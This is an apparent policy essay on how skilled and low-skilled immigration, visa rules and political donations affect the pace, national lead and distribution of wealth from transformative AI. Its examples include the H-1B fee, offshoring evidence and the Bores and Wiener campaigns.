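The administration has a second plan that doesn't depend on those cases. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every visa under the annual limits. Unlike the blocked payment, it would also cover foreign students hired straight out of American universities. It was still a proposal in early October.

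A third change, already in force, is a December 2025 rule that replaced the earlier lottery among applicants with one that gives better odds to those with higher wages. Registrations fell by nearly 40%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Employers still filled all 85,000 places for the 2027 fiscal year, as Legit.ng's *US Fills All 85,000 Slots For 1 Visa Type For Foreigners* notes, so the rule affects who gets a visa more than how many are issued.

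These measures may help AI companies compete with other employers for visas. A $100,000 fee is about five weeks' salary for a researcher at a company that pays $1 million a year, but eight months' salary for one at a small safety group that pays $150,000. Unlike the blocked fee, the proposed one would at least not apply to employers that are exempt from the annual limits.

### Speed

Most H-1B workers do work unrelated to advanced AI, such as writing business software or treating patients, and some of their inventions benefit everyone. Suppose a campaign takes three years to win more visas and each worker then contributes for 20 years. At an arrival rate of 10%, a 3% discount rate and no retained share, 35% of the ordinary value of their work remains, about twice the proportion for housing reform. The retained share is probably low, because transformative AI could do much of what engineers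 and scientists do now. This calculation leaves out the migrants' own gains.

A few of the people admitted would work on advanced AI. In *High-skilled immigration and international students are good for the U.S*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that talented people accomplish more in hubs such as Silicon Valley, where they can easily find each other, so scattering them across the world would slow innovation overall, at least until new hubs caught up. Ng means this as a warning, but someone who wants AI to arrive later would see the delay as a benefit.

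Suppose, as a rough illustration, that America's leading AI companies employ 20,000 researchers and engineers, and a visa reform adds 1,000 more who would not otherwise have done comparable work. Suppose also that 10% more researchers speed up progress by only 5%, because progress also depends on computing power. The reform would then speed up progress by 2.5%, so five years of work would take about six weeks less.

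These inputs are guesses, and the true effect is probably smaller, because some of the 1,000 would have done useful AI research elsewhere and each extra person will matter less as AI takes over more of the research. Even so, six weeks is far more than the three days that repealing the Jones Act might save. If the donor thinks that governments and safety researchers need all the time they can get, she should count the six weeks as a drawback.

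### Talent as a lead

*Strategic High Skill Immigration*, an essay from around 2017, argues that the same migration makes AI safer. If skilled people can move freely, they gather in the countries that already lead, which widens their lead. A country that is well ahead faces less pressure to race, so it can spend more on safe design. It can also regulate what happens inside its borders, whereas a treaty between rivals requires each side to trust the other not to cheat.

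The reform gains extra time only if it also slows China, which depends on where the migrants come from. If the 1,000 researchers all came from countries with no leading lab, the United States would be six weeks further ahead only because its own progress had sped up. It could pause for six weeks and keep its old lead over China, but AI would then arrive no later than it would have without the reform. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 would otherwise have joined leading Chinese labs with 10,000 staff. China's progress would be 1% slower, which would set it back about two and a half weeks over five years. The American lead would grow by about two months in all.

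Six weeks of caution late in the race might still be worth more than six weeks lost earlier, because safety researchers could use the later weeks to test nearly finished systems.

But a national lead helps only if the companies coordinate or the government makes them slow down. American AI companies also compete with each other, and new visas would supply all of them. A company that is six months ahead of every Chinese lab but two weeks ahead of an American rival has little room to be cautious. The essay's optimism is based partly on DeepMind and OpenAI having had safety teams and ties to effective altruism. That was weak evidence then, and it is weaker now that more companies are competing.

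A larger lead could also make the race more dangerous, because a rival that is falling behind may cut corners, steal more or consider force. The essay admits that spies are among the greatest risks of its proposal, since AI software is much easier to copy than a weapons factory. It names Klaus Fuchs among the physicists who chose to work on the American atomic bomb to keep it from the Nazis, but Fuchs also gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. The essay cites an estimate that espionage advanced the Soviet bomb by a year.

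Harsh treatment of foreign scientists can backfire too. The United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist, held him under house arrest for five years and sent him back to China in 1955, where he went on to lead the country's missile programme. The essay suggests recruiting people young enough to make friends and build lives in their new country, and reserving the most sensitive work for citizens.

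The essay also raises the danger that a dictator could take over the country where most of the talent has gathered and use AI to establish a permanent world government. A donor who worries about lock-in should ask who would control that country's lead in AI, as well as how large it would be.

Admitting more foreign talent might have smaller effects than either side assumes. The essay concedes that the scientists who arrived after the Soviet Union collapsed did not noticeably speed up American science. If that is a good precedent, more visas would add little to either the danger or America's lead.

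### Visas as a brake

Some people who fear fast AI progress have proposed ending or redirecting skilled immigration programmes, an idea debated on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good). H-1B rules could bar visa holders from working on AI, or on certain kinds of AI, and federal science funding could steer people towards other subjects. Supporters pointed out that the law already reserves some federal jobs for citizens and permanent residents, and that H-1B workers depend heavily on their employers. The restriction looks powerful in theory because so many of the top researchers come from abroad.

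Critics replied that immigration is one of the most contested issues in American politics, so a small group worried about AI would be unlikely to influence it and might lose the trust of Democrats by trying. A defender of the proposal conceded that skilled immigration won't end altogether, since right-wing populists don't end it when they win national elections. The $100,000 fee makes that prediction less certain, although courts have blocked the fee and employers still filled every place. A survey by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that 78% of people supported more skilled immigration, including 71% of Trump voters.

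That support doesn't make expansion easy either. Lawfare reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, talked mostly about electricians and other tradespeople when discussing the workers AI needs. He praised foreign scientists only near the end and proposed no visa reform.

A ban on AI work would also need a definition of AI. Economists routinely run regressions, which fit lines to data and are a simple form of machine learning, so a visa officer might turn away an economist who lists them on her CV. If the officer let her in, she could still work for a technology company and help it earn money to spend on AI. A narrower definition, such as training very large models, would be easier to apply, but the company could then assign that task to Americans and the immigrants' work to someone else.

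Another objection is that the restriction would keep out safety researchers. One participant said visa problems had already forced several especially valuable people to leave Berkeley, a centre of safety work. Critics also asked why, if work on AI is dangerous, anyone would restrict only immigrants from doing it. A rule for everybody would probably be no harder to pass and would leave fewer gaps.

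One supporter argued that if people who claim AI may kill everyone won't even back a temporary change to visa rules, perhaps they don't believe it. But people also avoid unpopular campaigns they expect to lose, so their reluctance reveals little about the danger.

Another participant looked for countries that might attract Chinese researchers but don't have large AI industries. Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore seemed plausible. Researchers moving there could slow China without speeding up the United States. However, if some of them would otherwise have gone to the United States, the American lead would shrink.

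### What companies do when a visa is refused

Restricting visas slows AI only if the work doesn't move abroad instead. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon (2023) tested whether restrictions push skilled work in general abroad, by combining records of H-1B applications with government survey data on the foreign operations of American multinationals.

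She compared companies in two ways. In 2004, the annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. This hurt companies that relied heavily on the visas more than it hurt others, so she compared how much each group then expanded abroad. In 2007 and 2008, employers applied for more visas than were available, so the government allocated them by lottery. The second comparison is more convincing because the companies differed mainly in their luck in the lottery.

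In both comparisons, companies that got fewer visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. Judging by the lottery results, companies hired about 0.4 extra foreign employees for each refused visa, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. The effect was strongest in work that involved a lot of research and development.

The largest AI developers probably resemble the most international companies in Glennon's data, since several already do research in more than one country. If each refused visa creates 0.9 jobs abroad, and a person there gets 70% as much done, the company loses only 37% of the work the refused applicant would have done. If it creates 0.4 jobs, the company loses 72%. The applicant might also join a competitor, which Glennon's figures don't include.

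Her study predates the current AI boom, and its results may not carry over exactly, because it is easier to replace a programmer in Seattle with one in Bangalore than to have a small team of top researchers work across an ocean. Still, it is strong evidence that refusing a visa does not necessarily remove a researcher from the field. Some of the jobs went to China, so a policy intended to slow American AI could strengthen the country that American companies say they are racing.

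### How the sign depends on her beliefs

In the earlier example, a broad expansion of skilled visas brings AI forward by 1.5 months and lengthens the American lead by two months. To judge whether this would help, the donor could value each month of earlier AI at −1, 0 or +1, and each month of extra lead at +1 if it allows more caution or −1 if it intensifies a race.

| Her view of earlier AI | Lead buys caution | Lead intensifies the race |
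|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Makes no difference | +2 | −2 |
| Good | +3.5 | −0.5 |

In this example, the sign of the result depends on her view of rivalry, while her view of speed mostly affects the size. If she thinks earlier AI is harmful, the case for more visas is fragile even if she expects a lead to allow more caution. If only half of the extra lead went to caution, the +0.5 would become −0.5.

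Restricting visas would reverse the signs in the table, but the −3.5 would become less than +3.5 because companies would move some of the work abroad, and any of it that reached Chinese labs would help the rival. The case for restriction is therefore weaker than the table suggests, even for someone who fears both fast AI development and an AI race.

A donor who isn't sure how a lead in AI would be used should leave out the effect on the AI transition when she estimates the value of broad visa reform. She can still support the reform for its benefits to innovation and to migrants. If she thinks the AI effects are probably bad, she should weigh them against those benefits and look for reforms that admit the people she wants without adding many AI developers.

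### Visas for safety researchers

If three of every 100 extra AI researchers work on safety, expanding visas for AI researchers in general makes AI safer only if each safety researcher offsets the work of about 32 others who speed up AI development. A visa reserved for safety researchers would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide who qualifies. AI companies could describe much of their work as safety research, and some of that work, such as training a model to follow instructions, also makes the product more useful.

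A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists bases a narrow visa on facts officials can check. It would admit founders of AI companies who have raised significant money from American investors, have set up in a designated poor area and will hire at least five Americans within a year. That visa would probably speed up AI development. A safety version could instead require a job offer from a university, a government testing office or a nonprofit on an approved list, and end if the holder moved to an AI developer. This would exclude good safety teams inside companies, but that seems worth accepting for a rule that is hard to abuse.

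Congress might take years to create such a visa, so the donor should first see what existing law allows. Many researchers need a good lawyer to help them use existing visas more than they need a new visa category. Nonprofit research groups can often hire on an H-1B outside the annual limits, and the O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability, has no annual limit.

Suppose a funder spends $1 million on legal help for 100 researchers, at $10,000 each, and ten of them could not otherwise have worked in the United States. The funder would then have spent $100,000 for each additional researcher able to take a safety job there. That would be good value if those ten would otherwise have done much less useful work at home, but not if a safety group in London would have hired them.

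### Faster security clearances

As Watney noted, the government can't quickly vet foreign-born AI experts. These experts are already in the country, so clearing them faster would bring their knowledge into government decisions while hardly speeding up AI development. That makes faster vetting a good choice for a donor who is unsure how to fill in the table.

Giving foreign experts access to secret documents carries a risk of espionage, which rushed background checks would increase. Officials could lower the risk by hiring more investigators and by letting each expert see only the documents relevant to one question. Five advisers with this limited access might be enough to improve an important decision, whereas the wider use of talent that *Strategic High Skill Immigration* proposes would expose far more secrets.

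The citizenship requirement is a harder obstacle to a security clearance than slow paperwork. A full clearance normally requires citizenship, and a permanent resident usually has to wait five years to apply for it. An Indian engineer on an H-1B may first wait decades for permanent residence, because the law limits how many people from any one country can receive it each year. If the donor expects transformative AI within ten years, faster background checks will help naturalised citizens at AI companies in time, but the engineer would need permission to advise on particular questions as a non-citizen, which American rules already allow in limited cases.

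## Admitting more migrants before labour loses value

Some people think AI makes it urgent for rich countries to admit more workers from poor countries, even though most of them will never work on AI. A Nigerian cleaner or a Bangladeshi farmhand wants to move because the same work pays far more in a rich country. If AI comes to do most work more cheaply than people can, rich countries will lose their economic reason to admit such workers, and poor countries will no longer be able to grow rich by exporting the products of cheap labour. Governments might then share the wealth from AI mainly among their own citizens or residents, so a woman who moved in 2029 could have an income for life while her sister, who applied ten years later, got nothing.

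The donor can check today's wage gains against data, but the claim about sharing is a forecast about politics under unprecedented conditions. She should therefore first ask whether the wage gains alone would justify a campaign for more visas.

### What a worker gains by moving

In *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) combined US census records with wage surveys from 42 developing countries, covering about two million workers around 2000. They focused on men aged 35 to 39 with 9 to 12 years of schooling from their home country, and compared those who worked in the United States with those who had stayed. After adjusting for prices, they estimated that such a man earns, on average, at least 5.65 times as much in the United States as at home, and gains at least $13,710 a year. The lower bound on the ratio ranges from 1.7 for Morocco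 to 16.4 for Yemen.

The main objection is that migrants may be more able or determined than those who stay, and so would have earned more anywhere. The raw wage ratio for men of the same age and schooling was 6.84. Clemens and colleagues lowered this to 5.65 by assuming that migrants differ from stayers as much in hidden traits as in recorded ones. They also collected 11 results from studies that recorded people's earnings before some of them emigrated. Hidden advantages inflated the wage ratio by no more than 36% in any of these results, which is far too little to explain a fivefold gap.

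Pritchett (2022), in *The political acceptability of time-limited labor mobility*, adds evidence from cases where chance decided who could migrate, such as Tongans moving to New Zealand and Bangladeshis to Malaysia. He puts the typical gain for someone with little schooling who moves to a rich country at about $15,000 a year. Wages in several of the 42 countries have grown a lot since 2000, so the ratios may have shrunk, but a $15,000 gain would still be five times the income of someone who would earn $3,000 at home.

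Suppose a campaign takes three years to win more visas and each extra worker then stays for 20 years. With a 3% discount rate, each worker's wage gains before transformative AI are worth about $133,000 if the arrival rate of transformative AI is 3% a year, $66,000 if it is 10% and $30,000 if it is 20%. If a donor's $1 million raised the chance of admitting 20,000 such workers by one percentage point, it would produce an expected $13 million in wage gains at the 10% rate, nearly all of it for people who would otherwise be poor. The one-percentage-point figure is invented, and immigration campaigns often fail, but a donor can find the work promising without any theory about AI wealth.

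### Estimates for open borders

If every country let in anyone who wanted to come, world output would rise by between 67% and 147%, according to estimates in a review cited by *A Radical Case for Open Borders* (Caplan and Naik, 2014). The estimates are so large because wage gaps between countries are wide and so many people would move. Gallup estimates from its polls that more than 600 million adults would like to leave their country for good.

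Borjas, in *Immigration and Globalization*, doubts that rich countries would stay as productive after hundreds of millions of people arrived. Mapping Ignorance's *A world of open borders* illustrates his worry with a country of ten million people. One million newcomers may adapt to its institutions, but 20 million might bring the institutions that kept them poor. When Borjas adds this effect to the standard model, the gains from migration can shrink to almost nothing. Caplan and Naik reply that even a fifth of the usual estimate would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. That reply is weak, because if institutions did break down, the gains could be much less than a fifth of the estimate.

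Clemens and Pritchett (2019), in *The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions*, answer him more directly. They ask how far migrants bring low productivity with them from their home countries, how quickly migrants become as productive as natives, and whether crowding slows this down. They conclude that, on current evidence, the best policy would loosen today's limits but not open borders. That conclusion is enough for the donor's decision, because no campaign she could fund would open a border completely.

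### If robots make the clothes

The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* describes what poor countries could lose. Textiles came first in almost every country that has grown rich since Britain did, because making clothes takes many workers and fairly simple machines. Japan grew rich faster than Britain, Korea faster than Japan, and China faster still. All of them depended on customers abroad who gained from their cheap labour. People don't buy socks for a connection with the person who made them, so once robots can make socks for less, the whole market will go to robots.

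Immigration could become harder as labour loses value. The strongest argument for admitting workers has been that natives benefit from their work, and that argument fails if employers no longer need workers. Even if AI replaced only office staff at first, many of them would look for the manual jobs that migrants now do. Poor countries could still sell oil and minerals, but a government that didn't need workers to earn this revenue would have little reason to share it, and anyone who staged a successful coup would gain control of it.

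This could take much longer than the arrival of a superhuman programmer. One reader of the article asked for evidence that robots will soon sew more cheaply than workers in poor countries, and the article offers none. Pritchett thinks it may be decades before machines can do jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms and caring for the old. He also points out that, without migration, the working-age population of rich countries will fall by 143 million between 2020 and 2050, while the number of people over 65 rises by about 100 million. He expects voters to accept many more foreign workers within a decade or so. If he is right, rich countries will admit more migrants anyway, and a campaign that succeeds now will bring the change forward by only a few years.

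The donor can't assume that the opportunity to expand immigration is about to end, or that ageing populations will lead countries to admit more migrants. Ageing steadily increases the pressure to admit them, but AI could remove that pressure at any point.

### Who would get a share

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to distribute income once machines generate most of it. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of shares and other assets. The government can pay out the fund's dividends as cash, as Alaska does, or spend them on public services, as Norway does. Under universal basic capital, the government gives each person their own shares, perhaps in AI companies or in a fund that tracks the whole market. People receive the dividends directly, though the law might stop them from selling the shares. A universal basic income also pays cash,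 but the government can fund it from taxes without owning any companies.

If US output grew to $300 trillion, about ten times today's, and the government distributed a tenth of it equally among 340 million people, each would get about $88,000 a year.

Trammell and Ho refer to "citizens" but don't propose a rule for who qualifies. A national fund could copy either of two existing approaches. Alaska pays people who have lived there for a full calendar year, including permanent residents who aren't US citizens. Federal law makes most new permanent residents wait five years for many welfare benefits.

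Early admission is worth most if the government hands out capital only once. A single grant of shares would go only to those who qualified on the day, and they could keep the shares even if they later left the country. A fund that pays out every year, by contrast, can add newcomers later or drop people it used to pay.

Her share of the wealth from AI would also depend on which rich country admitted her. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that American voters can demand a share of this wealth because their government can tax or even seize the leading AI companies, while 193 other countries have no such companies. He warns that the richer of these countries could fall far behind if they try to do without American AI, even while their economies keep growing. But he also thinks Germany and Japan could use their manufacturing skills to secure a lasting place in the AI economy. A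 migrant to Germany would get a German wage today, but her share of AI wealth would depend on which course Germany took.

Being left out would matter less if rich countries sent a lot of money abroad. In the same example, 1% of US output would be $3 trillion a year, or about $430 for each of the seven billion people in poorer countries. Pritchett puts today's aid and development philanthropy at around $200 billion, a fifteenth of that amount. The Argument finds little precedent for large transfers that last. An extra $430 would make a big difference to someone living on $1,000, but she would still have only about a sixtieth of what an American received without working. Such transfers would therefore ease poverty without removing the advantage of having moved.

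Cheap AI could also help people who don't migrate, by giving them good teaching, medical advice and engineering plans for almost nothing. Another reader of the *sweatshops* article imagined villages pooling money for a few robots and buying more with what the robots earned. Leicht warns that foreigners may not get the best systems. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, they included no firm or government from outside the United States. But an older model could probably diagnose most of a rural clinic's patients. The clinic would still need land and medicine, which AI can't provide. I expect cheap AI to narrow the gap in health and schooling more than the gap in income.

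### Five years to a passport

The five-year wait for American citizenship begins only once a migrant has permanent residence, which can take much longer than five years to get. Caplan and Naik reported in 2014 that relatives of people already in the country typically waited 7 to 12 years for a family visa, and that Mexicans waited about 20. The table gives the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time a migrant can apply for citizenship.

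| Her situation | Years until she can apply | 3% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets permanent residence today | 5 | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| Gets it after a three-year campaign | 8 | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| Gets it after ten years in a queue | 15 | 64% | 22% | 5% |

The deadline is the day the government decides who qualifies, which might come well after AI has transformed the economy. If transformative AI arrives at a rate of 10% a year, a three-year delay before that decision raises the chance that someone admitted after the campaign becomes a citizen in time from 45% to 61%. If permanent residents qualified, as they do for Alaska's dividend, she would only need to have arrived by the deadline, and her chance of doing so would be 74% even without a delay.

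A temporary worker could lose her right to stay in the country much sooner. Someone on an H-1B visa who is laid off generally has 60 days to find another employer, change her status or leave. She could lose her job to AI years before it transforms the whole economy and before anyone proposes a fund.

The donor can combine these considerations into an estimate of the retained share. Suppose she gives a 15% chance to a catastrophe that leaves nothing, 40% to a world where people still pay for human work and half the wage gain continues, and 45% to a world where labour loses nearly all its value. In that last world, she sees a one-in-four chance that the rich country shares its wealth widely, including with the migrant, but sends little abroad. The migrant would then be $40,000 a year better off than at home, which is 2.9 times the present wage gain. This outcome adds 0.33 to the retained share,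 and continued work adds 0.2.

At a 10% arrival rate, each extra worker's 20 years are then worth about $130,000, compared with $66,000 if nothing continued after transformative AI. About $40,000 of the difference comes from sharing AI wealth. If those payments continued forever, first to the worker and then to her descendants, the $40,000 would be closer to $110,000. Most of that depends on an outcome that the donor gives an 11% chance, though nobody could show that 3% or 25% would be wrong.

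### Permanent or temporary

Residents may not want to share with people who have just arrived. Caplan and Naik cite a large literature finding that the presence of immigrants makes natives less supportive of the welfare state, although most studies that measure government spending directly find little effect. According to Econlib's *Friedman on immigration*, the free-market economist Milton Friedman approved of illegal but not legal immigration, because legal migrants could claim benefits. Existing recipients of an $88,000 dividend would have an even stronger motive to exclude newcomers, since each new recipient would slightly reduce everyone else's share.

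A common proposal is to admit more migrants on worse terms. Caplan and Naik suggest charging them extra taxes, barring them from benefits or never letting them vote. Pritchett wants voters to decide separately who may work in their country and who may become a citizen, and to admit many more temporary workers. The six oil-rich Gulf states already separate the right to work from citizenship. They have 41.8 million migrants from poor regions and 13.1 million natives, while Europe, with nearly 700 million natives, has 30.6 million such migrants.

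Under terms like these, workers get the wage gain but no claim to AI wealth. In the donor's example, a permanent place is worth $130,000. A temporary place that a new worker fills whenever the last one leaves is worth about $90,000, because the wage gain can continue for as long as people pay for human work. Three temporary places are therefore worth slightly more than two permanent ones. If politicians would accept ten temporary workers for every permanent one, she should fund the temporary scheme, provided the workers can change employers and get help if someone abuses them. Temporary workers would also spread the gains by sending money home. Clemens and colleagues cite a survey in which Filipino men working abroad sent home 60% of their income.

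Even permanent status is less secure than it sounds. Caplan and Naik note that legal immigrants can be deported for something as minor as possessing marijuana. Citizens are much harder to deport, but the government could still cut their payments. Trammell and Ho answer the fear that states will stop supporting people whose labour they no longer need by noting that every developed country already supports many people who don't work, above all the old. This is less reassuring for migrants, because old people vote and are other voters' parents. If the government gave migrants shares in their own names, it would at least have to seize property openly to take them back.

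Some of this protection is already available. Millions of permanent residents of the United States qualify for citizenship but haven't applied, and applying costs several hundred dollars. A donor who takes the sharing argument seriously could pay their fees without any change in the law or any new migration.

### Backlash

A campaign for more immigration might help elect a government that handles AI badly. In a symposium from the Independent Institute, the economist Garett Jones suggests that high immigration may be behind the recent rise of populism in the United States and Europe, and that this reaction could weaken the institutions that growth depends on. Pritchett recalls that admitting refugees in 2015 badly damaged Angela Merkel politically. He also cites 2018 polls in which 58% of Germans and 71% of Italians wanted fewer immigrants.

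This risk matters even though the donor's reform is small. The 20,000 workers in her example would gain about 96,000 discounted years of higher wages before transformative AI. If she values each of those years at half a year of healthy life, the benefit is 48,000 healthy years. If a worse government's decision about AI cost everyone alive one healthy year, a 1 in 170,000 chance that the reform caused that loss would cancel the whole benefit.

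She shouldn't trust that figure much either, because the reform could also shift politics the other way, and a government hostile to immigrants isn't necessarily careless about AI. The political effect also depends on what people object to. The Argument reports that worry about crime is the main reason Americans turn against immigration, and that support for skilled migrants stayed strong even during the backlash of 2024. Twenty thousand more people with jobs waiting for them would hardly stand out among the million or so who get permanent residence in a normal year. A national fight over their visas might do more damage than their arrival, so she should prefer reforms that attract little attention, such as hiring more staff to process applications.

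The donor could also work in countries where a backlash would do less harm to AI policy. In the same polls, 26% of Spaniards and 23% of Japanese wanted more immigration, about the same as the 24% of Americans, and neither country controls a leading AI company. In 2018, Japan created a visa to recruit 500,000 time-limited workers by 2025. A worker who moves there gets a higher wage, which is most of what the donor can be confident about, but gives up the better chance of sharing in American AI wealth.

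### Do closed borders speed up automation?

Pritchett makes another argument linking migration to AI. At the event recorded in Brookings' *People over Robots* (2023), he said that American companies invent machines to drive trucks because the law won't let them hire the many foreigners who would gladly drive at American wages. Scarce engineers therefore spend their time replacing workers who are abundant worldwide. "False necessity is the mother of dumb invention," he said. The machines then spread to countries with no shortage of workers. He had recently seen a French supermarket chain announce self-checkout in Kenya, for example.

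The claim is plausible for physical work. In 1964 the United States ended its bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers, and California's tomato growers switched to mechanical harvesters within a few years. But engineers had already built the harvester by then, so this is stronger evidence that labour shortages lead employers to buy machines than that they lead people to invent them.

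Pritchett's argument has little bearing on frontier AI. He says that Moore's law, the rapid growth of computing power, "kind of just happened to us", and that his complaint is about moving physical objects. The leading AI companies have tried hardest to automate programming and research, which an employer can already buy from India or Poland without getting anyone a visa. They would still want to automate that work if every trucking firm in America could hire from abroad. Admitting more drivers and carers might slow spending on robots for those jobs, and so keep human work valuable a little longer after AI can do all desk work. The donor could count that as a small extra benefit to the migrants, but it gives her no reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later.

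## Election campaigns

Election campaigns produce results sooner than most of the reforms the donor has considered so far. A candidate who wins in November takes office in January and could vote on an AI bill that spring. But a losing campaign usually achieves very little, and donors can't know in advance which campaigns will lose. In 2026, supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules spent more than $110 million on American elections, so she can at least look at what that money achieved.

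### Who will be in office

An official can help the transition most if she is in office when people make the main decisions about AI. For each of two terms, the table gives the chance, counting from December 2026, that transformative AI arrives during that term.

| Term | 3% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives, 2027 to 2029 | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| Presidency, 2029 to 2033 | 11% | 27% | 36% |

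Transformative AI is more likely to arrive during the presidential term because that term is twice as long. At an arrival rate of 20%, this advantage nearly disappears, because there is a one-in-three chance that transformative AI arrives before the term begins.

Members of the House usually stay for more than one term. If a new member has a 90% chance of keeping her seat at each later election, the chance that she is in office when transformative AI arrives is 38%, 69% or 83% at the three rates. A first win in a safe seat is therefore worth much more than a single two-year term.

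The main decisions may also come before AI has transformed anything. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and 2028, the current president and the newly elected Congress will make many of them, and money spent on the 2028 elections will come too late to affect those. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, the decisions will come later, and someone who won in 2026 could be running a committee by then or could have retired.

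### Bores and Wiener

The two candidates who most excited AI safety donors in 2026 were Democratic state legislators who had already passed AI laws. Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a milder one that the governor signed in 2025. Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving for people worried about AI, considers SB 53 the best AI safety bill passed in the United States.

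Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win in November. The best-funded group opposing him was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light federal regulation of AI, and its main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By June it had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Its donors include Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, so both networks have commercial interests behind them.

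In April 2026, Neyman argued in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that Leading the Future was attacking Bores to frighten other politicians away from AI safety, not really to lower his chances. Bores was already the underdog, so the network could take credit when he lost. Neyman had heard from people working on AI policy in Washington that the strategy was working. He also thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him national press coverage.

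Bores lost on 23 June with 34% of the vote to 39.1% for Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. If about 90,000 people voted, as in other recent primaries there, he lost by around 4,600 votes. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him and Public First $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzes federal filings, puts their combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

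Nobody can say how much of the five-point gap was due to the attacks. Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire and former mayor. The money supporting Bores may have lost him votes too. At a debate in June, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the tech figures backing him, Fortune (2026) reports.

Wiener won the race for California's 11th district, the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up after nearly 40 years. Under California's rules, the top two candidates in the June primary go on to the November election regardless of party. Saikat Chakrabarti, who had made his money in technology, spent nearly $10 million of his own and came third, according to the L.A. Times' *In race for Pelosi’s seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). Wiener therefore faced Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom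 Pelosi had endorsed. Chan conceded on 4 November. Wiener led by 55% to 44% with 57% of the votes counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener might well have won without that money, since he had a long record on housing, a strong local base and a double-digit lead in early counts from the June primary.

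### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million during the campaign. It backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit reported, with two races still uncalled. By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. A donor can't use these records to compare the networks' skill, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were already sure to win.

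White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the money she counted came from crypto. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

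Public First, on the other side, also had failures, backing several Republicans who lost. Its successes included Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had promoted AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. It had also helped Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a close primary.

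A national swing to the Democrats decided many of these races, so the results are little evidence of whether the advertisements worked. Still, the results seem to have weakened the threat that Leading the Future hoped to create. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters much more than the industry's money on this issue.

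### An earlier primary in Oregon

Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign is the best-known earlier attempt by effective altruists to elect one of their own to Congress. Flynn had worked on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown, and he ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, with preventing pandemics as his main cause. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him. House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats beat Republicans, added nearly $1 million.

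Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, behind Andrea Salinas, a state legislator backed by unions and Hispanic members of Congress, who won with about 37%. Protect Our Future alone had spent over $750 for each of Flynn's roughly 13,000 votes.

His advertisements made him well known, but he had no record in Oregon politics, and his rivals criticized him because a billionaire, Bankman-Fried, was paying for them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year, which embarrassed many of the causes he had funded. Bores and Wiener were much stronger candidates because each had won local elections and passed laws. A donor should probably treat $10 million from one outsider as a liability for the candidate as well as a help.

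### What campaign money buys

Candidates who spend more win more often, but donors also prefer likely winners, so the pattern doesn't show that money wins votes. Steven Levitt (1994) reduced this problem by studying pairs of House candidates who faced each other more than once and comparing how their spending and votes changed between elections. An extra $100,000 in 1990 money, about $250,000 today, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In a race with 200,000 voters, that is a cost of at least $380 a vote.

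Experiments give better evidence, because campaigns can choose at random which voters to contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

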